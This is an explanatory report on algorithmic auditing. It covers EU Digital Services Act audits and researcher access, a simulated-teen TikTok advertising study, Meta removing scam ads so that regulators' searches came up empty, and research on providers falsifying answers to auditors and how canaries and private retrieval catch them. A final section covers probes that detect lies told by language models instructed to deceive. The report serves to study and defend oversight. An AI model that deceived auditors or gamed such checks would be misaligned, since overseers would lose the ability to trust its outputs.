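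A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to adopt a written response to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject them if it explains why. The Commission, to which these auditors report, can then investigate and fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### What the company-paid auditors need not test

For every obligation, the rules require the auditor to test the platform's internal controls and analyse information about whether it complied. The auditor must test the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts about compliance or decides that tests are necessary. It could therefore check a ban on personalised advertising to children by reading the policy, interviewing the engineers and confirming that somebody had approved the right settings, without looking at a child's feed.

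Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, write that published audits have relied mostly on methods developed for financial reporting and IT controls. Those methods suit systems that, unlike recommendation algorithms, change little from month to month. Solarova and colleagues design algorithm tests, so they have some interest in such tests becoming compulsory, but the Commission's rules plainly allow the practice they describe.

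The auditor also bases its criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. Suppose a platform aims to review 90 per cent of complaints within a day and manages 92 per cent. The auditor can confirm the figure and record a pass, even if the slowest 8 per cent include the most serious complaints. If the auditor thinks the benchmark is too easy, it can say so and change its conclusion to "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

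The rules would have helped the Ad Observatory in one respect. The Act requires the largest platforms to publish an archive of their advertisements, and auditors must check whether information a platform has to publish contains material errors or omissions. A company-paid auditor should now look for omissions such as a gap of 100,000 advertisements. However, the auditor would still check the archive against the Act's definition of an advertisement, which excludes posts that advertisers pay influencers to make.

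### Researchers' access under Article 40

Under Article 40, researchers apply to the platform itself for data that anyone can see there, such as public posts. For other data, a public authority decides on access. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* gives users' personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of this other data.

The national regulator, or Digital Services Coordinator, of the country where a platform has its EU base decides whether researchers get access to the platform's data. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply there directly or through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards it. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply at home because the regulator expects many applications. This spreads the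 first assessments across countries, but Coimisiún na Meán still makes every final decision about platforms based in Ireland.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks, and may use it only for that purpose. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator decides whether to make them. Researchers must publish their results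 free of charge.

The Act laid down this procedure in 2022, but the details came only with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which came into force on 29 October 2025. Applications now go through a shared online portal. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold and can suggest how to provide it, for example in a secure room instead of as a download. The coordinator does not have to follow those suggestions.

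The catalogues address a problem that the Weizenbaum Institute identified: researchers must request specific data without knowing what a platform collects. To repeat the Instagram study with Instagram's own data, for example, a researcher would need to know whether the platform scores photos for nudity and keeps the scores. But each platform writes its own catalogue, so researchers may never learn of a dataset it leaves out.

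If this route works, a vetted researcher could request figures for every Instagram user in the EU, including those who would never install an add-on, whereas AlgorithmWatch had to generalise from the feeds of 26 volunteers. But fewer people can use this route. A newspaper or campaign group with no research organisation behind it may not qualify, although such groups carried out some of the best-known earlier audits. Hartmann and colleagues want the law to give journalists and non-governmental organisations access as well.

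### The Commission's decisions on access

Access to public data has led to more conflict so far, because the platforms handle those applications themselves. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, and often left them with partial or unreliable data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

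In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. One of the three grounds was that X obstructed researchers. Its terms of service barred even eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and its application process had needless barriers. The other two grounds were X's deceptive use of blue check marks and its poor advertising archive.

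Facebook had relied on a similar ban on automated collection when it confronted AlgorithmWatch. After the decision against X, a platform takes a serious risk if it uses such a ban to keep eligible researchers away from public data. It isn't clear that this would have protected either of the 2021 projects, because their add-ons copied personalised feeds and the Weizenbaum Institute counts personalised recommendations as non-public data. Volunteers may share what they see, but the Act gives researchers no explicit right to collect it from them without the platform's consent.

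### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

Auditors can do without volunteers by creating accounts for fictional users. Solarova and colleagues did this on TikTok, using software to run the accounts, which gave them black-box access without the company's help. They acknowledge that this may break TikTok's terms, but argue that Article 40 permits it for research on systemic risks.

Researchers wanted to know whether TikTok obeys Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. Under the Act, a video counts as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays a popular teenager to praise its lipstick but pays TikTok nothing, the ban doesn't apply to that video.

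Each pair of accounts consisted of a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same sex and the same interest. The software first spent a day signalling each account's interest to TikTok by searching for relevant videos, watching them to the end, liking them and saving them. It then used every account for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, through a German internet connection. It ran both accounts in a pair at the same time so that time of day could not explain differences between them. The team dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify.

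The remaining six accounts received 7,095 videos. An AI model classed 1,346 of them as advertising, based on three frames from each. Some were advertisements that TikTok was paid to show. The rest were promotions by creators or brands, most of which carried no label.

| Account | Paid advertisements that matched its interest | Promotions that matched its interest | Profiling effect for promotions |
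|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 | 86 points |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 | 60 points |
| Fitness, minor | None shown | 40 of 45 | 84 points |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 | 67 points |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 | 93 points |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 | 87 points |

The last column needs some explanation. A beauty account might see beauty promotions simply because TikTok is full of them, so the researchers calculated

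profiling effect = share of an account's promotions that match its interest − share on the same topic among other accounts of the same age

For the minor interested in gaming, 93 per cent of promotions were about gaming. The other two minors saw no gaming promotions, so the effect is 93 percentage points.

TikTok showed the three minors 28 paid advertisements and the three adults 515. The adults saw more videos, but advertisements also made up a larger share of their feeds, about 11 per cent compared with 1 per cent for the minors. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the letter of the law. The evidence is strong that TikTok limits how much paid advertising minors see, but much weaker that it doesn't profile them, because they saw so few advertisements. Three of the seven shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to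 the other minors. If interests made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8 per cent of the time, so this result neither establishes profiling nor rules it out.

Of the 237 promotions that the minors saw, 217 matched their interests and only 14 carried a label. In the paper's main comparison, the profiling effect for these promotions was five to eight times as large as for the paid advertisements shown to adults. That comparison varies the kind of video as well as the age group. For promotions alone, the effect was larger for the minor in every pair, but by a much smaller margin.

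TikTok may not be targeting promotions at anyone. Its algorithm recommends videos on topics that a user has liked, and it treats an unlabelled promotion like any other video. If nine in ten videos in a feed are about beauty, then about nine in ten promotions will be too, even if the algorithm takes no account of whether a video is selling something. The profiling effect can't distinguish this from deliberate targeting, because it doesn't account for how many ordinary videos matched the account's interest. The distinction hardly matters for policy, because a 16-year-old who likes make-up videos still gets a stream of tailored and mostly unlabelled promotions, which the ban on profiling was supposed to prevent.

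### What simulated accounts cannot show about real users

Each of the six accounts simulated a single, unchanging interest. Real teenagers have several interests, stop halfway through videos and follow their friends. They have often used the platform for years, whereas these accounts were less than two weeks old when the study ended. All six used TikTok's website on a desktop computer. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but still expect their findings to hold for other topics and places, which is a lot to infer from three pairs of accounts in one country.

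The accounts also gave TikTok birth dates that matched their roles. Some real 15-year-olds claim to be adults when they sign up, and TikTok may show them as many paid advertisements as it showed the adult accounts. The ban applies only where a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, so this design may have left out the minors whom the ban protects least.

Classification is another source of error. Two researchers each checked 113 of the videos by hand and agreed with the model on the type of advertising in about nine cases out of ten. Because they sampled every category, the check gives a fair idea of how often videos classified as promotions really were promotions, but less idea of how many promotions the model missed. If only 5 per cent of the 5,749 videos classified as ordinary were really promotions, the model missed nearly 290.

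Simulated accounts also can't measure harm, because they have no real users who might buy something or feel worse about their appearance. The study showed what TikTok sends to an account with a given age and set of likes. Finding out how many teenagers have a similar experience would require volunteers or TikTok's own records.

### Which questions each route can answer

| Route | Who chooses the question | Good for finding out | Main gap |
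|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' browsers | Researchers | What some real people saw, and what a platform's archive leaves out | How common it is among all users |
| Article 37 audit | The law, with the platform's benchmarks | Whether the platform's controls exist and work | Harm that the law doesn't cover |
| Article 40 data access | Researchers, with a regulator's approval | Patterns across all users | Data that the platform doesn't keep or list |
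| Simulated accounts | Researchers | Whether a single trait, such as age, changes the feed | How closely real users' feeds resemble it |

The TikTok study found promotions that the yearly audit is not designed to find. An honest auditor who checked TikTok against Article 28 could pass it, because these promotions fall outside the ban. The researchers were free to look at other kinds of selling, so they could show how much the definition leaves out.

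The routes would be more useful if each built on the findings of the others. Volunteers could notice a pattern, tests with simulated accounts could show what triggers it, and a vetted researcher could measure how many people it affects. The company-paid auditor, who has the best access, could then examine the algorithm responsible. The Commission's rules already let auditors draw on vetted researchers' published work when they assess how a platform handles risks. But the rules' list of outside evidence that should make an auditor doubt a platform's compliance names official reports, guidance and earlier audits, but not independent research. Adding it would oblige auditors to run their own tests when credible outside findings contradict what a platform has told them.

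Users have little say in any of these routes. Volunteers could refuse to take part, and those who installed Ad Observer could see what it had collected and decide whether to add details about themselves. The Instagram study investigated a suspicion that creators already had, though most were too afraid of losing their accounts to talk to the press. Under Article 40, a regulator acts on users' behalf in weighing their privacy against the value of the research. Under Article 37, an auditor must check whether the platform tested its assumptions about risk with the groups most affected. The auditor must also name any third parties it consulted, but the rules do not require it to consult users.

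## When the provider changes its answers for the auditor

The archive in which the Ad Observatory found gaps is part of Meta's Ad Library, a database of Facebook and Instagram advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024, regulators in Japan were searching it for scams, such as investment tips from fake celebrities. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (first published 31 December 2025) draws on internal documents in which Meta's staff called these searches a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

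To prepare for the test, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. They wanted to make such advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing.

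Meta had feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion worldwide, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, or up to another $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Japan did not impose this rule, but Taiwan did. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scams in advertisements fell by 96 per cent, although Meta's own tests found that scam advertisements immediately fell by at most 29 per cent.

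Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the deletions were not misleading. The company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and Stone argued that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform.

The deletions protected people who would otherwise have seen those advertisements, but they also made the library a poor guide to the scams that remained. Suppose 10,000 scams are running and the regulator's usual search terms bring up 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the same searches will find none, although 95 per cent of the scams are still running. According to an earlier article in the series, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that its platforms showed users worldwide 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day.

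Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India, with a list of likely search terms for each country. It also set its systems to recheck every advertisement that appeared in a new library search, so regulators' searches for scams helped remove them from the results.

The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that in August 2026 Japanese authorities asked Meta and four other companies to strengthen identity checks and to report in writing by 16 October how many fraudulent advertisements they had removed. The authorities can't tell from the number removed how many fraudulent advertisements remain.

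### Why a declared audit can differ from what users experience

The Japanese regulators had not declared an audit, but Meta could see what they were looking for. Most official audits give the provider even more warning. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that regulators normally have to notify a platform in advance. The provider knows when the audit will happen and often receives the auditor's inputs through a separate channel, so it can run one model for the auditor and another for everyone else, or keep a single model and correct a few embarrassing answers before sending them.

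Audit data can also differ from reality when the provider does not intend to deceive. Researchers have found errors in data that Meta supplied for academic work, and Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a study of political polarisation. During the 2024 European elections, TikTok's official data service for researchers did not match what its public site showed. The auditor reaches a wrong conclusion whether or not the provider meant to deceive, but a regulator would want to punish only deliberate deception.

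An auditor who relies on a single channel that the provider controls cannot detect changed answers by asking more questions, because any set of answers that looks fair could have come from a fair model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) therefore compares the official channel with a second source, ideally the service that the public uses. Auditors can collect answers from that service through volunteers' browsers or simulated accounts.

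The two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the provider is honest. An official channel might list an applicant's sex, for example, while the public form asks only for a name. The researchers guessed sex from first names, which was right 94 per cent of the time, and treated the provider as dishonest only if there were more mismatches than wrong guesses could explain. In their simulation, 127 comparisons exposed the manipulation about 70 per cent of the time. The auditor has to learn the accuracy of the guesses from an outside source, such as a census, because a provider that supplied the figure could understate it and pass off its false answers as wrong guesses.

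### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot and colleagues measure how easily a provider can cheat in an audit of the demographic parity gap. In earlier theory, such as *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, which limits the false answers the provider can give. Godinot and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the provider keeps its real model unchanged and alters any answers it likes before sending them to the auditor.

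Suppose the audit set contains 200 people from each of two groups, and the tolerance for the gap in approval rates is 0.05. The model approves 130 people in the first group and 118 in the second, so the approval rates are 0.65 and 0.59. The gap is 0.06, and the provider should fail. If the provider reports two of the 400 answers falsely, telling the auditor that the model approved 120 people in the second group, the gap falls to 0.05 and the provider passes.

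In general, the provider must change at least

(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up to a whole number. The smaller group matters because each change there moves the approval rate furthest. If one group had only 40 of the 400 people, four false answers would be enough to hide an excess of 0.10, which might mean that one in ten members of that group had wrongly lost a loan.

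### Canaries

To catch false answers, the auditor can include some inputs whose true answers it already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the provider changes the answer to even one canary, the auditor knows the provider has lied.

Let n be the number of inputs in the audit set, m the number of answers the provider changes, and k the number of canaries. The provider may recognise some canaries and leave them alone, so let q be the chance that it fails to recognise one. The probability of catching the provider is

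1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Canaries detect large lies much more reliably than small ones. With two false answers among 400 and q = 0.8, each canary has a 0.8 × 2/400 = 0.004 chance of exposing the lie, so five canaries expose it 2 per cent of the time and 50 expose it 18 per cent of the time. If the provider has to hide an excess of 0.10, it needs 20 false answers, and 50 canaries expose the lie 87 per cent of the time.

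A canary's known answer has to be the one the provider gives its real users, even if that answer is wrong. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting canaries by querying the provider's public service or by paying people to label them, but the second method can make an honest provider look dishonest. Their own credit model was right for 82 per cent of customers. If the auditor used the correct answers for five customers as canaries, an honest provider with that model would get at least one wrong 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.82⁵).

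An auditor who knows only the correct answers can still check whether the provider's answers contain an unusual number of errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this in *Robust ML Auditing*, using models that predicted people's employment from US census data and models that recognised features in photographs of celebrities. Providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points before their answers looked too inaccurate to be honest. On easy tasks, such as recognising a smile, unmanipulated models made few mistakes, so a provider could hide almost nothing when the audit set was large enough. On the other tasks, it could still hide part of the gap when the auditor checked 5,000 answers.

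The auditor must also keep its known answers secret. A provider that knows them can always choose a set of answers that looks both fair and accurate enough. Public test datasets are therefore unsuitable for this purpose, even if they are carefully labelled.

### Getting answers without revealing the questions

More canaries would help, but each one takes effort to obtain. Godinot and colleagues instead try to make the provider change more answers, by hiding which ones the auditor will look at. Their protocol has three steps:

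1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of inputs, and the provider records its model's answer to every one.
2. The auditor secretly draws a random audit set from the candidates and retrieves those answers.
3. The auditor computes the gap on the audit set and checks the canaries it has placed there.

The second step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch an entry from a database without its owner learning which one. The simplest way is to download the whole database, but that would reveal all of the provider's answers.

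A small example shows how the encrypted version works. Suppose there are five candidates, and the provider's answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means approval. The auditor wants the third answer, so it writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and encrypts each number separately. The provider sees five scrambled numbers and cannot tell which one is the 1. The encryption nevertheless allows arithmetic on the scrambled numbers. The provider multiplies each by its own answer in the same position and adds up the results. Without the scrambling, the sum would be

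(0 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

The provider sends back the scrambled sum, and the auditor decrypts it to find that the third answer is 1. The Ethereum Foundation's *A Sharded PIR Design* explains that the provider has to include every entry in the calculation, because skipping one would reveal that the auditor didn't want it.

The provider could still switch to a different list of answers during the audit. To prevent this, the protocol uses de Castro and Lee's scheme from *VeriSimplePIR*. Before the auditor requests anything, the provider sends it a short digital fingerprint of the whole database. The provider must later prove that its replies come from the database that matches the fingerprint. It can still put false answers in the database, but it cannot change them once the audit begins.

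This takes little computing time. Godinot and colleagues measured about one millisecond per retrieval from a database of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. Retrieval from a database of 8 gibibytes took 3.6 seconds.

A simpler method would also stop the provider from tailoring its answers to the audit set. The provider could seal each answer separately, so that it could not change any of them once the auditor named the ones it wanted opened. But with private retrieval, the provider never learns which inputs the auditor chose, so the auditor can use the same canaries again the next year.

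Godinot and colleagues also claim that the auditor learns only the answers in its audit set, which matters to a provider worried about trade secrets. Ordinary private retrieval doesn't guarantee this, because it protects only the person asking. In the scheme they use, the answers are arranged in a grid and each reply contains a whole encrypted column, so an auditor could decrypt the neighbouring answers too. A provider could reasonably insist on a stricter version that prevents this.

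### Theorem 1 and the experiments

The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, without knowing which part the auditor will see. Let d be the true gap in the candidate set and ε the tolerance. Let N_min be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set and n_min its size in the audit set. According to Theorem 1, a provider that wants to pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ can do so by changing

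(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, rounded up. The square root is a safety margin. A random draw can show a larger gap than the candidate set as a whole, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing has to push the gap some way below the tolerance.

Godinot and colleagues applied the formulas to models they had trained on three datasets. The first covers credit card customers, and the model predicts who will default. The second covers criminal defendants and comes from an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The third, HateDay, contains Twitter posts, and the model detects hate speech. The candidate set was always twice as large as the audit set, and the tolerance was half the true gap. The last two columns of the table give the chance of catching the provider with 50 canaries.

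| Data and groups compared | True gap | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, sex | 0.028 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 0.044 | 27 of 6,750 | 107 of 13,500 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marital status | 0.009 | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 0.027 | 34 of 6,750 | 134 of 13,500 | 18% | 33% |
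| COMPAS, sex | 0.148 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set nearly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. For hate speech, the chance remained tiny, and the auditor would need about 1,200 canaries for a 50% chance of catching the provider. This matters less because the provider was hiding a difference of only 0.4 percentage points.

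### Where the extra protection comes from

The provider has to change about four times as many answers in the hidden audit, but the candidate set is also larger. A canary's chance of exposing the provider depends on the share of answers that are false, so the fourfold increase overstates the benefit.

The earlier audit covered 400 people in two equal groups, with a gap of 0.06 and a tolerance of 0.05. If the auditor hides these 400 in a candidate set of 4,000, the provider must change 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 answers to bring the gap in the candidate set down to the tolerance. That is ten times as many as before, but still one in every 200, so each canary is just as likely to detect the changes.

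The provider needs a safety margin to pass reliably, and this protects the audit. A provider that changes only 20 answers will fail about half the time, because the gap in a random draw is about as likely to be above the tolerance as below it. Under Theorem 1, a provider that wants a 95 per cent chance of passing needs a margin of √(2 ln 80 / 200), or about 0.21. It can't achieve that, since the tolerance is only 0.05 and a gap can't be smaller than zero. At best it can remove the gap completely, which takes 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 false answers. This raises the share of false answers from 0.5 to 3 per cent, and the chance that 50 canaries catch the provider from 18 to 70 per cent.

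This is an improvement, but it depends on the audit being imprecise, which also hurts honest providers. If approval rates are near one-half, the standard error of the gap is about 0.047. An audit of a model with no gap would then measure one above 0.05 about three times in ten. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing a larger audit set, but a dishonest provider then needs a smaller margin and fewer false answers.

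Enlarging the candidate set adds little once it is several times the size of the audit set. By the usual correction for sampling from a finite population, an audit set half the size of the candidate set has 71 per cent of the sampling error it would have with an unlimited candidate set. An audit set a tenth of the size has 95 per cent.

The share of false answers nearly doubled in the experiments because the provider hid half of the gap in the ordinary audit and all of it in the hidden one. In all seven rows, the margin in Theorem 1 was larger than the tolerance, so the target was unattainable. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in some of their settings, where they instead counted the changes needed to bring the gap to zero. The share would have risen tenfold if they had set the tolerance at nine-tenths of the gap, and not at all if they had set it at zero.

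A provider might also pass with fewer changes than the table suggests. Godinot and colleagues write that their protocol forces a provider to falsify many more answers, but Theorem 1 shows only that the number it gives is enough to pass, not that the provider needs that many. In the credit data, the gap between the sexes is 0.028, and its standard error would be at most about 0.009, which is the value when approval rates are near one-half. A provider that reduced the gap to 0.006 would pass about 80 per cent of the time, which was the target in the experiments. That would take about 118 false answers instead of 152, and the chance of detection with 50 canaries would be 30 per cent instead of 36.

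### Protecting small groups

Small groups are a bigger weakness, because a provider can hide serious harm to them with few false answers. If a minority makes up 8 per cent of the audit set, the provider can hide an excess of 0.10 by giving false answers for only 0.8 per cent of the people in the set. With fifty canaries spread evenly across the set, the auditor would catch the provider 27 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent if the groups were equal in size. Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing the audit set so that both groups are well represented.

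The auditor can also choose its canaries more carefully. The provider has to change the answers of one in ten members of the minority, so a canary from that group is much more useful than one from the majority. If all 50 canaries came from the minority, the provider could change majority answers instead. But if 25 came from each group, the auditor would catch the provider about 87 per cent of the time, whichever group's answers it changed. However, it is difficult to find 25 members of a small minority whose true answers the auditor knows.

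### Manipulation without false answers

Canaries cannot detect a provider that gives the auditor and the public the same answers but has chosen its model to serve its own interests. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is based on the fact that many models can be about equally accurate overall and still give different results for particular people. A lender that wants to refuse a particular applicant could train many such models and keep one that refuses them. It could also train a single model and edit its parameters until the applicant's result changes.

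The researchers tried such edits on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and two sets of credit records. They could reverse the decision for every person in their validation data except one, without changing the predictions for the other people they checked and while keeping the model's error score within 1 per cent of the original. Black-box tests would not reveal the edit, because the edited model's outputs are consistent across all queries. An auditor with the training data and code could find it by retraining the model, but retraining would not expose a provider that had trained many models and disclosed only the one it preferred. To prevent this, Chou and colleagues suggest that providers register their method for choosing a model before they start.

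Changing answers for the auditor is less of a problem when the audit measures the parity gap. If a provider searches through equally accurate models, finds one with a smaller gap and uses it for everyone, it has done what Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to do. The change can still harm people the audit doesn't measure, such as one applicant with a grievance or a group that nobody thought to compare.

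### What the protocol needs from each party

The regulator must be able to impose the protocol, because a provider with something to hide won't volunteer. OpenSCHUFA could not have made SCHUFA label a million invented borrowers. New York's law would not be enough, because it doesn't bind providers.

The regulator also needs to control the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues would allow either side to propose the set and let the other request changes. If the provider leaves out the districts where its model performs worst, a random draw from the remaining candidates will miss them. And because the provider knows the whole set, it can give fair answers for those candidates while treating everyone else as before. The auditor could avoid this by running the provider's model on encrypted inputs, which would make a candidate set unnecessary, but that is still too slow and cumbersome for most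 models.

The provider has to label the candidates and run the software. As with repeat tests, it also has to keep a dated copy of its model, so that it can't blame a mismatch with a canary on an update.

The auditor has to get the true answers from users or from the public-facing service. It can query some services directly. The Student Borrower Protection Center, for example, got loan rate quotes from Upstart's website, as anyone could at the time. The public can't query a hospital's sepsis model or an employer's hiring tool, so the auditor needs people who remember or can document how the system treated them. With white-box access, the auditor could also look for signs of false answers in the model's internal workings, as Goyal and colleagues have tried.

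Using real people as canaries can lower q, the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. A bank keeps records of everyone it has scored, so if the candidate set mixes a few real applicants with thousands of invented ones, the bank can look up the real ones and answer truthfully only for them. The auditor would do better to fill the whole candidate set with past applicants. The bank would then have a record of every candidate but would not know which of them had shown the auditor their letters.

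For the same reason, users should supply letters or screenshots they already have. A data subject access request would give the auditor better evidence, but the provider would then know who was collecting evidence.

People whom the system has refused may be the most useful canaries. Suppose the bank refuses 40 per cent of a disadvantaged group and hides an excess gap of 0.10 by telling the auditor that it approved some of the people it refused. It would have to lie about a quarter of them. With q = 0.8, ten canaries from among those refused would expose the bank 89 per cent of the time. The auditor would also need some approved applicants from the other group as canaries, in case the bank lied about them instead.

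## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

An auditor who can't find enough canaries can ask to see more of the model's internal workings, send the model more queries, or analyse the answers with a more powerful program. Providers and auditors mostly argue about access. Goyal and colleagues argue that the two sides should negotiate over access, data and computing power together, because more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. Their experiments measure when this is possible.

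### Training a program to do the audit

The researchers needed an auditor whose resources they could set exactly, so they used a small neural network, which they call a probe. They trained it to audit by showing it many examples with the right answers.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's prediction, such as "approve". The next level adds the raw score behind the prediction. A neural network computes that score in stages called layers, and higher levels reveal the numbers in the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is measured by the number of queries, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe, which are the values that training adjusts.

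The researchers trained a new probe for each combination of the three resources and tested it on examples it had not seen. They then drew curves through the combinations whose probes performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects a point with many queries and little access to one with few queries and a lot of access, the auditor can trade queries for access.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
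|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the demographic parity gap? | Did the provider report the model's answer for a different person? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | From a single query up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
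| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

### Estimating a fairness gap

The researchers trained the 1,650 classifiers on invented data about two groups. They rewarded or penalised differences between the groups during training so that the gaps would vary widely. They then trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Access matters little here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's predictions. The auditor can already see those predictions, and the main difficulty is having too few of them.

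An auditor can subtract one approval rate from the other without training a probe, so larger probes did better partly because of how the experiment was designed. In the main version, the probe received the details of every query and a measure of distance between every pair of queries. With 100 queries, the input was 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one unit per layer. Even the largest probe is tiny by current standards, so these results don't show that fairness auditors need powerful computers.

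### Detecting substituted answers

A bank whose model refuses an applicant could instead send the auditor the model's result for a similar applicant whom it approved. In the experiment, the substitute was the most similar person with the opposite prediction and about the same level of confidence. When substitutes were chosen without matching confidence, their scores were close to the cut-off, and the raw score alone was enough to identify them almost perfectly.

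With matched substitutes, a probe given only predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because an approval looks the same whoever receives it. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05. That layer comes straight after the input, so it probably retains details of the applicant that later layers discard, and these can reveal that the model processed a different application from the one the auditor sent. About 100 queries per model were enough, and a larger probe rarely helped.

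These gains bring the average AUC to about 0.69. If a provider falsified two of 400 answers, a probe with that AUC would on average rank about 123 honest answers as more suspicious than each false one. The average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing, so an auditor with more data would do better.

A provider could also run a second, fairer model for the auditor and hand over that model's hidden layers. Those layers would match the auditor's inputs, so a probe for mismatches would find none. Canaries could still expose the second model.

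### Detecting lies by language models

The third audit used existing transcripts in which someone asks a language model whether a statement is true. The model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

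The table gives the average AUC across the four language models, using the largest probe:

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

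Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave better results than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. The language model's input included the instruction to deceive, and its hidden layers may carry traces of that instruction that don't appear in the reply. Adding more layers helped little on average, probably because the layer nearest the output already contained most of the information the probe could use.

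The figures for text alone underestimate what an outside auditor could do, because the probe received a scrambled summary of word counts and had no source of facts. One transcript includes the claim that Bishkek is a kind of Kyrgyz food. Anyone with an encyclopaedia could catch that lie without access to the model's hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. Access to hidden layers would be more useful where an auditor can't look up the truth, as with a model's account of its own reasons.

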